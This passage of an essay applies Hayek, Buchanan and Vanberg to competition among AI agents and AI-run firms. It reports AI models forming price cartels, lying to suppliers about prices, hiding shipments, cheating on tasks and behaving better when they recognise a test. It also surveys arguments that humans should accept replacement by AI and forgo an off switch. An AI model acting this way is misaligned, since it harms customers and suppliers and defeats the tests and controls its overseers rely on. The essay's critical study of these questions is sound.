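Twelve agents each began with 10 units of a resource. In every round they met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received double the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so nobody could return a favor directly, but donors learned how their partners had recently treated others. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined them for the next generation. The experiment ran for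 ten generations.

An agent does better in this game by free riding. If it starts with 10 units, gives away 5, and later receives a gift of 5, doubled to 10, it ends up with 15. Had it given nothing, it would have ended up with 20. If every agent works this out, nobody gives and they all stay at 10.

Reputation can prevent this. In a standard model, a strategy of helping only those who have helped others can hold its own against free riders if

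q × b > c,

where b is the benefit of a gift, c is its cost to the giver, and q is the probability of knowing how the other agent has behaved. Here b is twice c, so q has to exceed one half. The same ratio, c/b, set the threshold for group selection. There, followers of a costly rule benefited one another because they lived in the same group, and here they do so because they can recognize one another.

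All the agents had information about their partners, but only some societies used it. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, with increasingly elaborate strategies for punishing free riders. They did better still when the researchers let agents spend resources to punish one another. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse and gained nothing from the option to punish. GPT-4o did worst, and its agents became less trusting over the generations. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the agents happened to start with.

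All the selection in this experiment took place within societies. The six richest agents in each society survived, which by itself favors stingy agents, and no society replaced another. So the Claude societies overcame Vanberg's free-rider problem without group selection, by making free riding unprofitable. The large differences between societies would give group selection the variation it needs. Had the societies competed, the cooperative ones would presumably have won, but the experiment didn't test this.

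Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a new generation may represent users replacing an agent that does less well than its peers, or developers replacing a model or its instructions. Either way, whether people would benefit depends on whom the agents cooperate with. They hope for self-driving cars that share the road sensibly, but note that nobody would want agents to collude against humans.

### Vending machines and cartels

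Something similar has happened in simulated business. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 began coordinating prices when they learned that they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then soon sold below it. A cartel is cooperation at customers' expense, so free riding helped customers here. If sellers learned to solve Vanberg's free-rider problem as well as the Claude societies did, buyers could face higher prices.

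Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports a later round. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. None of the three newer models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

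GPT-6 Astra earned the most when each model ran its business alone, averaging $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it never lied. The most dishonest models did not earn the most, even though a fake quote can get a real discount. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, Opus 5 made $11,182, Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and Opus 5.5 made $9,235 despite its invented prices. Subtracting the fees for running the models, $810 for Astra and $104 for Sol, still leaves Astra slightly ahead of Sol.

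Five models are too few to show that honesty increases profits. Astra may simply be better at business, and might have earned even more if it had lied. But the results count against the idea that deception is so profitable that a market would quickly eliminate any honest seller.

Another problem with the tests is that models may realize they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon's tests, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the vending-machine simulation and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It traded timidly, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. This result doesn't show how it would run an actual vending machine.

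In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real economy. By early December 2026, the fifteen businesses listed had made 12 sales between them, and each business had lost money. Losses ranged from $18 to $503, the largest at a company that prints same-day funeral programs. So far, human customers have selected against all of them, mainly by not buying from them. Most new businesses lose money at first, so this may change.

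Winning businesses don't grow, open branches or pass their methods on to newcomers in any of these tests. Simulated customers and suppliers determine how much each model earns over a year, and then the test ends. People could turn the results into selection by using the ranking to choose agents. If they look only at the final bank balance, they will choose Sol over Grok without learning that both lied to make money.

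### Pricing software at German filling stations

Competition between pricing algorithms has already cost drivers in Germany money. Software that sets fuel prices became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

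No list showed which stations used the software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread. A station might buy the software because its local market was changing anyway, which would make a simple comparison of stations with and without it misleading. The economists therefore relied on decisions at brand headquarters, which affect many stations at once and have little to do with any one station's local market.

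In an early working-paper version by Assad and the same co-authors, the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If it had merely helped stations predict demand or save costs, stations without competitors should have gained too. The evidence is stronger still from places with exactly two stations, where margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software but stayed the same if only one did.

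The most likely explanation is that the software weakened competition. A station that cuts its price gains customers until its rival notices and matches the cut. The cut may be worth making if the rival takes a day, but if the rival's software responds within minutes, the cut wins hardly any customers and loses money on every liter, so neither station has a reason to try. GPT-5.6 Sol could profit by undercutting its cartel, but a filling station facing fast software can't. Competition can weaken this way without anyone proposing a minimum price, and the economists knew of no direct evidence that any brand or software company had behaved anticompetitively.

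The harm is hard for any one driver to notice. A 28 percent increase in a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a liter adds about €1.10 to the price of filling a 50-liter tank. In a town where both stations use the software, drivers can't see what fuel would cost without it. People still do the choosing, and the stations still need customers, so the first two of the four conditions hold. But the third fails locally because no nearby station sets its prices without the software. Laws against price fixing may not help if no one has agreed on a price.

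Of the five bodies of evidence, only this one shows selection by a real market, and it covers only part of the process Hayek had in mind. Brands bought the software, presumably because they expected it to be profitable. The economists measured what stations earned, but not whether stations with the software expanded while others closed. The software also consisted of pricing programs from 2017, not agents that can write email or make up a supplier's quote.

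### Ten generations at most

The five studies are more different from one another than the phrase "competing AI agents" suggests:

| | What varied | Who or what selected | How the trait passed on | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Versions of a message | A simulated audience | Training on the winners | People preferred the trained pitches but couldn't check them |
| Vaid | Honest and cheating code | An automatic test, then agents choosing what to copy | A shared record | None, as no one used the code |
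| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies for giving | Wealth at the end of a generation | Newcomers read survivors' strategies | None |
| Andon Labs | The model running the business | Simulated customers and suppliers | It didn't | None in the simulations |
| Assad and colleagues | Whether a station used pricing software | Fuel brands, in a real market | Buying the software | Drivers paid more |

Only Vallinder and Hughes repeat variation, transmission and selection over generations, using groups of twelve agents in a ten-generation game without people. None of the studies follows real AI-run firms or agencies while some grow at the expense of others, so they cannot show which traits such a process would favor in the long run or whether people would be better off.

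The gap matters because selection can favor opposite behavior in the short run and the long run. A seller that lies gains today but may lose its suppliers next year. In the numerical example of the Price equation, the useful rule gained ground for eight generations and then lost it. An experiment that stopped at the eighth generation would have given the wrong answer about the long run, and most of the experiments with AI agents stop well before that.

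### How much depends on the developer?

AI agents from rival developers behave differently even though they compete for roughly the same customers, so competition alone probably doesn't determine their behavior. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share, and one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

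According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, so one company's models can differ almost as much as the whole field does.

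A range this wide suggests that how developers train their models matters a great deal, and that competition leaves them room to do it well. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the seven best places, face real competition. The figures don't prove that deliberate effort made the difference, because the models also differ in size, ability and cost, but a developer that wants an honest agent can evidently sell one. Behavior also changed within one company, from Opus 5, which joined every cartel it could, to Opus 5.5, which joined none. Andon's tests don't show whether Anthropic aimed for that change.

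Such scores depend heavily on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Rankings can also reverse. Opus 5.5 was the most honest model in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

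A more serious doubt is whether models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. The forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, it cheated in 7 percent. The same sentence reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent, although the two have identical scores on Gray Swan's tracker.

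peralice calls this result, which took a couple of days' work, very tentative. If it holds up, it is a mild version of what Harris's model predicts, in which evaluators who reward good behavior under observation also favor systems that can tell when they are being observed. Developers may still have made these models more honest overall, since even the untested rate fell from 57 to 34 percent between the two versions. But a customer who picks an agent for its low score on a public test is selecting for both honesty and skill at recognizing tests, and can't tell from the score how much of each the agent has.

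## Do undesigned outcomes then lose their claim to trust?

People can lose their reason to trust what competition among AI-run firms produces without gaining any reason to think it bad. Similarly, a customer who learns that some AI agents behave better when they recognize a test has less reason to trust an agent's good score, but hasn't learned that this particular agent cheats.

### Two kinds of evidence

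Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, gives examples of both. A detective has a suspect's fingerprints on the murder weapon and DNA from the scene, then finds video of the suspect somewhere else at the time. The video is rebutting evidence because it gives the detective a reason to think the suspect innocent. In another example, someone sees a surface that looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. This is undercutting evidence because the surface would look red even if it were white. It may still be red, but its appearance no longer supports that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* attributes the distinction to the philosopher John Pollock.

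The survival of a rule can be evidence that it serves people. We have reason to trust that evidence when the four conditions hold: people do the choosing, institutions need people, harm shows up in time and in some groups before it reaches all of them, and enforced rules block gains from force and fraud. If these conditions fail, survival is weaker evidence, but the rule may still be a good one.

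Suppose half of all new business practices are good for the people they affect, and that where the conditions hold, good practices are four times as likely to survive as bad ones. Then 80 percent of the survivors are good. If the conditions fail and good and bad practices survive equally often, only 50 percent of the survivors are good, the same share as before selection. Now suppose doctors find a pattern of illness among customers of firms with a certain practice, and this pattern is nine times as likely if the practice is bad. The chance that the practice is good falls to 31 percent if the conditions held, and to 10 percent if they didn't. So undercutting evidence doesn't show that a practice is bad, but it leaves us with less reason to trust the practice if signs of harm appear later.

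Much of the case against trusting AI-driven selection is undercutting, meaning that it removes a reason to trust the outcomes without showing that they are bad. For example, Kulveit's argument that institutions may stop needing people removes a reason to expect them to treat people well. The higher margins at German filling stations, by contrast, are rebutting evidence, since drivers actually paid more. If we knew that selection favored firms that spend as little as possible on people, a firm's success would be a reason to distrust it. But we can't infer what selection favors just from the failure of a condition that Hayek's defense relies on.

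### The case for leaving things alone

One response is to keep trusting undesigned outcomes by default, because the planners who would replace them still lack the dispersed knowledge that prices reflect and still have interests of their own, whatever drives selection.

James Buchanan supplies much of the material for this view in *Beyond Pragmatism*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, although he draws a different conclusion. He complains that American governments from the New Deal onward corrected one market flaw after another, and that people assumed each correction would work as intended. Economists eventually began to treat officials as ordinary people and developed theories of government failure to match their theories of market failure.

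AI could make both problems worse. An official who struggles to keep up with banks will struggle more with firms that change their methods every week. Better software may help the official, but it will also help the lobbyists, and it gives a self-interested official more power to misuse. Putting one agency in charge of everything is also risky. *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought* (Vanberg, 1994) quotes Hayek's objection to "all exclusive, monopolistic power to experiment in a particular field". If one agency designed every AI-run firm, all of them would share its mistakes, and there would be no firm outside the plan to compare them with.

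These are good reasons to be wary of planners, but not to trust the outcome they would disturb. A patient isn't healthy just because his doctor is incompetent. Buchanan makes this point against Hayek in a note to the same chapter, where he grants that reform may be difficult, "but this is no argument that its alternative is ideal". The faults of planners help us estimate how much harm intervention is likely to do, but we still have to compare that with the harm of doing nothing.

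"Leave things alone" and "keep what has lasted" used to be nearly the same advice, but they conflict when practices change quickly. Hayek's presumption favored rules that people had lived with for generations. Suppose a country has always required a human judge to decide custody cases, and competing court-services companies start replacing judges with software. A government that leaves the companies alone is protecting a new practice at the expense of one that has lasted, so Hayek's argument would seem to favor keeping the judges.

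### Trust that depends on the conditions

Vanberg, who had raised the free-rider objection in 1986, tries in the 1994 article to rescue Hayek's claim by narrowing it. He thinks a claim about evolution has content only if it specifies the constraints under which the competitors compete. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of tennis can predict roughly what kind of player will win a tournament, but without the rules, we can predict only that the winners will be good at winning. Vanberg admits that Hayek never specified the constraints for cultural evolution and reconstructs them from what Hayek wrote about markets.

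The four conditions are one way to fill this gap. If a practice meets them, its critics must show that it does harm. Otherwise, its defenders can't appeal to its success, and both sides must argue from its effects. The burden of proof therefore varies by case, sometimes within a single company. A supermarket's bread deserves the presumption in its favor because customers taste it the same day, but a preservative that might cause illness in twenty years doesn't, even if it sells just as well.

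But deciding whether the conditions hold can require the knowledge that Hayek thought reformers lacked. Even the economists who studied German filling stations could only infer which stations used pricing software. The condition about harm is the hardest to judge in advance, because nobody knows how long an undiscovered harm will take to appear. Companies will claim that every condition holds, and their rivals will dispute this.

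This objection is serious but seems manageable, because officials can make some rough checks without knowing whether a practice is harmful. They can ask whether customers are able to leave, whether the firm would lose money if people stopped dealing with it, and whether anyone still does things the old way. If no one does, officials can maintain an alternative for comparison. For example, a health ministry could keep a tenth of its hospitals on a different drug-dosing system.

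### Choosing the rules and leaving the results open

Buchanan and Vanberg want people to choose the framework deliberately and leave what happens within it undesigned. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, Buchanan says he has no faith in social evolution, which may produce "social dilemma as readily as social paradise". He has in mind the prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does what is individually best and everyone ends up worse off than if they had coordinated. In the fishing village, for example, everyone trades and gets 7, when everyone could have had 10. The villagers could all agree to a rule against selling fish, and nobody would need to plan who fishes where.

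Buchanan judges such rules by whether people agree to them. He looks for changes that substantially everyone could accept, starting from the rights they have now. He declines to describe a good society because people who do so are often willing to impose it. In his example, a rich man's asset yields $100,000 a year, half of which he pays in tax. The government spends the $50,000 on programs worth only $10,000 to him and $20,000 to a poor man who earns $5,000, so their real incomes are $60,000 and $25,000. If the rich man gives the poor man a third of the asset in return for an end to the taxes and programs, their incomes rise to $66,667 and $38,333. Both gain because the programs cost $50,000 but were worth only $30,000 to them.

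The owners of AI-run firms could make a similar bargain with people who have no capital, offering shares now in return for a limit on taxes later. But Buchanan's poor man has something to offer only because he has a vote. An owner who no longer feared voters would have little reason to offer the shares.

In *Hayek and the Forces of History*, Buchanan accuses Hayek of failing to distinguish choosing rules from choosing the results that emerge under them. Hayek saw that nobody can plan the results of a market, and he extended the point to the institutions that constrain the market. Buchanan thinks this extension was a mistake, which Adam Smith avoided because he understood that markets need suitable laws.

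Vanberg thinks Hayek often agreed with this. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek compared the liberal to a gardener who creates good conditions for growth, and in a 1947 paper he favored using the legal framework to make competition as beneficial as possible. German economists of the Freiburg School called this *Ordnungspolitik*, policy for the framework of an economy, and distinguished it from intervention aimed at particular results. Vanberg applies the distinction to cultural evolution. People can't direct it toward a chosen outcome and still learn from it, but they can set rules so that what survives tends to suit the wishes of the people living with it. Since nobody knows the best rules in advance either, he wants alternative frameworks to compete.

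In a later article, *Darwinian paradigm, cultural evolution and human purposes*, Vanberg quotes the American economist John R. Commons, who thought that economists study a kind of artificial selection because their subject involves human purposes. On this view, choosing a legal framework resembles breeding animals, where breeders influence which traits last without designing the animal.

Some disagreement with Hayek remains. Peart and Levy (2008), in *Discussion, construction and evolution*, find that Buchanan opened the constitutional order itself to public discussion and change, while Hayek thought it best left unarticulated. The line between framework and result can also be hard to draw, though Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* goes too far in arguing that whether an order counts as constructed or spontaneous depends entirely on the observer's perspective. A law that makes owners liable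 for what their AI systems do is clearly part of a framework, and a law that fixes the price of milk clearly isn't, but a law that requires a person to approve every dismissal could be either.

### Who could enforce the rules?

Buchanan acknowledges that people have a reason to break even rules they all agreed to. In the village, a lone trader gets 11.95 while everyone else obeys the ban, which is 1.95 more than the 10 he would get by obeying it. A fine of 2 removes the temptation if inspectors catch every offender. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be about 20, or two years' income. If they catch one in a thousand, it has to be nearly 2,000, which no villager could pay.

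AI-run institutions make violations harder to detect and to punish. They may make too many decisions for inspectors to read, so the chance of catching a violation could be small. A fine can't take more than the firm owns, and software can't be sent to prison. An owner might also let a fined company go bankrupt and start another with the same software. Enforcement therefore has to become much better at detection, or reach someone or something behind the firm.

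Courts could hold the human owners responsible. This familiar method should work as long as the owners exist, have enough to lose and can control what they own. It works badly if the firms mostly own one another.

Automatic limits, such as trading halts on stock exchanges, are fast enough and don't require anyone to understand the trades, but they respond only to what a machine can measure. AI monitors could look for more, but their developers would have to select them too. If developers reward monitors for seeming vigilant, they will get monitors that seem vigilant but may not be, for the reason Harris gives about deceptive designs.

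The best prospect may be to control access to what AI-run firms need, which is electricity, computing power and, if they deal with people, a way to receive payments. Far fewer businesses provide these services than there could be AI-run firms, so a government could forbid power companies, data centers and banks to serve any firm without a registered owner and readable records. A firm would then need help from a large and visible business to evade the rule. The approach would fail if the power companies and banks were themselves AI-run and beyond control, or if firms could easily move abroad.

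All these methods need a government that uses its power on people's behalf. In a passage that Vanberg quotes, Hayek says governments strong enough to protect people from violence make a complex voluntary order possible, but sooner or later tend to abuse their power. A government that gets its revenue from AI-run firms would have an extra reason to be lenient with them. Competition between frameworks may not help either. Countries compete to offer rules that suit people when people can move, but they will compete to suit AI-run firms if the firms are the ones that move and provide the revenue.

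### A shop and a supply network

Imagine a corner shop where an AI system chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers, while people from the neighborhood do the buying. Someone who favors leaving the shop alone would say that officials don't know which cheese the neighborhood likes, and that customers can go elsewhere. Someone who applies the four conditions would mostly agree, because the shop needs its customers, they would notice moldy cheese within a day, and there are two other shops nearby. The presumption wouldn't cover a preservative with delayed effects, or the prices if all three shops used the same pricing software. Nor is the shop's success evidence of how its former assistants are doing. Buchanan and Vanberg would presumably leave the stock and prices to the shop, but insist on honest labels and an owner whom customers can sue.

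The three approaches differ little here because customers do most of the selecting. They would differ more if the customers were AI agents too.

Mines, factories, freight companies and insurers could come to use AI agents that deal only with one another. This alone needn't be strange, since a steel mill also sells only to other firms, but the mill's orders depend in the end on people buying cars. If the AI network would shrink when people stopped buying, their choices still discipline it, though weakly and indirectly. Otherwise, it is close to Critch's production web.

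The argument about planners only partly holds for a closed network. Officials would understand the network even less than they understand a shop, so they could easily make things worse. But dispersed knowledge was worth protecting because it included what people wanted and what they knew of their own circumstances. A rising copper price in the closed network leads other agents to use less copper, but it contains no information about whether any person wants the pumps they are making.

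In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), Buchanan argued that a market's order exists only as the outcome of voluntary exchange among its participants. He thought even an all-knowing planner couldn't reproduce it, because people don't know what they will choose until they face the choice. He meant this as a defense of markets, but it doesn't obviously apply to the closed network, however intricate its trades become, because no people choose anything there.

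The network doesn't earn a presumption of trust under the four conditions, but that doesn't prove it does harm. A network that mined asteroids for its own use might harm nobody. Its critics would still have to show that it threatens something people need, such as water.

The framework approach is more useful in this case. A government could cap the water and land the network uses, tax its energy, and leave its internal trades alone. An inspector can read a water meter without understanding the network's contracts. The cap works only if people can still shut off the water, so a government would be wise to set it while they can.

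### Why design needs evidence of its own

Even if nobody can trust the closed network, it doesn't follow that someone should plan it instead. When the conditions failed in the earlier example, the chance that a surviving practice was good fell from 80 to 50 percent. A designed replacement has its own chance of being good, which the failure of the conditions doesn't raise. If that chance is 40 percent and the stakes are the same, replacing the practice is a mistake even before we count any losses from the change itself.

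Buchanan observes that people often compared an actual institution with an ideal one. He partly blames the way universities divided the subject between economists, who studied how markets work, and political scientists, who wrote about what governments ought to do. It would be easy to make the same mistake by comparing actual AI markets with an ideal regulator.

Designers are also products of selection. Officials win elections or promotions, AI companies win customers, and a planning system would be chosen for its performance on someone's tests. We can therefore ask of any designer whether people chose it, whether it depends on them, whether its mistakes would show in time and whether anything stops it from using force or fraud. A planning agency that no longer depended on people would be no safer than a network that no longer depended on them.

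But designers can make it easier to find out whether they were right. Vanberg points out that engineers design every car although nobody designs the car market, so design and competition can work together. A government can try a new rule for AI-run firms in three regions, compare them with regions that don't have the rule, and drop it if the three regions do worse.

### Welcoming AI successors

Every response so far has judged outcomes by what they do for people, which some technologists consider a prejudice. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Its organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI could spread consciousness much further,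 and have better experiences than any human has had, people should let it.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, holds a similar view. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his proposal that humans not resist the rise of AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him comparing AI systems to children, whom no parent would want to control with an off switch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that such ideas have gradually gained momentum, though some advocates explicitly oppose the destruction of humanity.

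The argument has some force. People have often denied moral weight to outsiders for reasons that later looked arbitrary, and if an AI system could suffer or be happy, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should matter. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts how Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Humans also owe their position to a process that eliminated many other species, and self-interest may bias us towards thinking that process should stop with us.

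A second version relies on the process itself. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the name Beff Jezos, founded a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he describes it as having faith in a process of adaptation and following the "will of the universe", with no particular allegiance to biological life.

These two versions don't fit together well. Faggella's argument supports accepting a worthy successor, but selection favors whatever gets copied, and a system needn't be conscious or happy to be copied. Competition could fill the world with AI systems that feel nothing, or that are very productive but miserable. *Should The Future Be Human?* treats consciousness and distinct individuality as conditions for accepting AI successors, and markets don't test for either. So anyone who cares about the flame has good reason to want more control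 over which AI systems spread. Beff's version has no such condition, so Hayek's own remark that long survival gives cockroaches no moral value counts against it.

The main objection to a worthy successor is that people haven't agreed to be succeeded. Vox argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. One view in *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong discussion, is that people may protect their own lives and lineage even if somebody proves that another arrangement is better. A critic there asks whether AI companies could then ignore arguments against their business plans in the same way. But refusing to be replaced is different from replacing others without their consent.

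The political scientist Larry Arnhart suggests a similar basis for Hayek's ethics in *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* (2013). He thinks Hayek should have argued that if people want to satisfy the full range of their desires, they need both the morals of small groups and the morals of commerce. Because this argument starts from what people want, it can hardly recommend that people disappear against their will, though it can recommend many things they would find uncomfortable.

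Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a different kind of criticism by explaining why the belief that AI deserves to inherit the world appeals to people who build advanced AI. Most of them know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as heroes, and the belief relieves this tension. This is undercutting evidence, because the belief would appeal to them whether or not it was true. It doesn't show that the belief is false, and humans have at least as strong a motive to believe that humans should continue.

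### If AI systems count as lives

Hayek's population criterion might seem to support the successionists, since he says evolution tends to maximize the prospective stream of future lives. In *A Liberal Utopia*, a review of *The Fatal Conceit*, the physicist Frank Tipler goes much further, arguing that evolution will tend to increase the number of lives without limit, if physics allows it.

Tipler first works out how far growth could go on Earth. He thinks an economy ultimately produces knowledge, a form of information, and thermodynamics limits how much information anyone can process with a given amount of energy:

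I = E / (kT ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, E the available energy, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. If people could convert the Earth's whole mass into energy and work at 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, the limit would be about 10⁶⁴ bits. He puts the information in the economy of the time at no more than 10²⁵ bits. The limit is far higher but still finite, so he concludes that civilization will very probably spread into space, where he thinks the number of lives could grow forever.

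Hayek had human lives in mind when he wrote about future lives. On the next page, he says that human bodies and traditions are mainly adapted to producing other human beings. In his review, Tipler doesn't count AI systems as lives either, although in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) he urges readers to give up the idea that humans are the highest level of intelligence.

If AI systems do count, the criterion can turn against people very quickly. Suppose an island's power supply can support 1,000 people, and each person uses as much power as 1,000 AI systems. Replacing 900 people makes room for 900,000 AI systems. If each AI life counts for w human lives, the replacement raises the total when

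100 + 900,000w > 1,000,

which means whenever w is more than one thousandth. In general, the criterion favors replacement if an AI system's share of a human life's weight is greater than its share of a human's resources. The remaining 100 people would then have to go for the same reason.

*Eigenism* (2026) describes the ethical version of this problem, in which a hundred trillion AI systems have lives just barely worth living. The example adapts Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with barely good lives would be better than a smaller and much happier one. *Eigenism* avoids this conclusion by tying moral weight to connection and to what each individual uniquely contributes, so trillions of near-copies share the credit for what they have in common. But a trillion AI systems that differed in interesting ways would seem to bring the problem back.

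It also isn't clear what would count as one AI life. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, each holding many separate conversations. If every ten-minute conversation is a life, a single copy running without a break has 52,560 lives a year. An operator could double that by halving the length of the conversations. Because the number of lives depends so much on how they are counted, it can't be used to judge which order is better.

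The same uncertainty affects a well-known argument for caution. As *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* explains, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that the future could hold far more than 10²³ human lives, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than saving billions of people now. But if AI lives count equally, the total might be no smaller if AIs wiped out humanity and settled the galaxy. The argument can therefore support either caution or accepting that AI will replace humanity, depending on whose lives one counts.

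Hayek said we can hardly claim that increasing mankind is good in any absolute sense, so even a criterion that counted AI systems would only describe what selection favors. In the same chapter, he did assert a duty to resist creeds that would destroy the basic principles of the market order, but that duty depends on not wanting millions of people to starve. It therefore gives nobody a reason to defend an order that would replace those people with AI systems.
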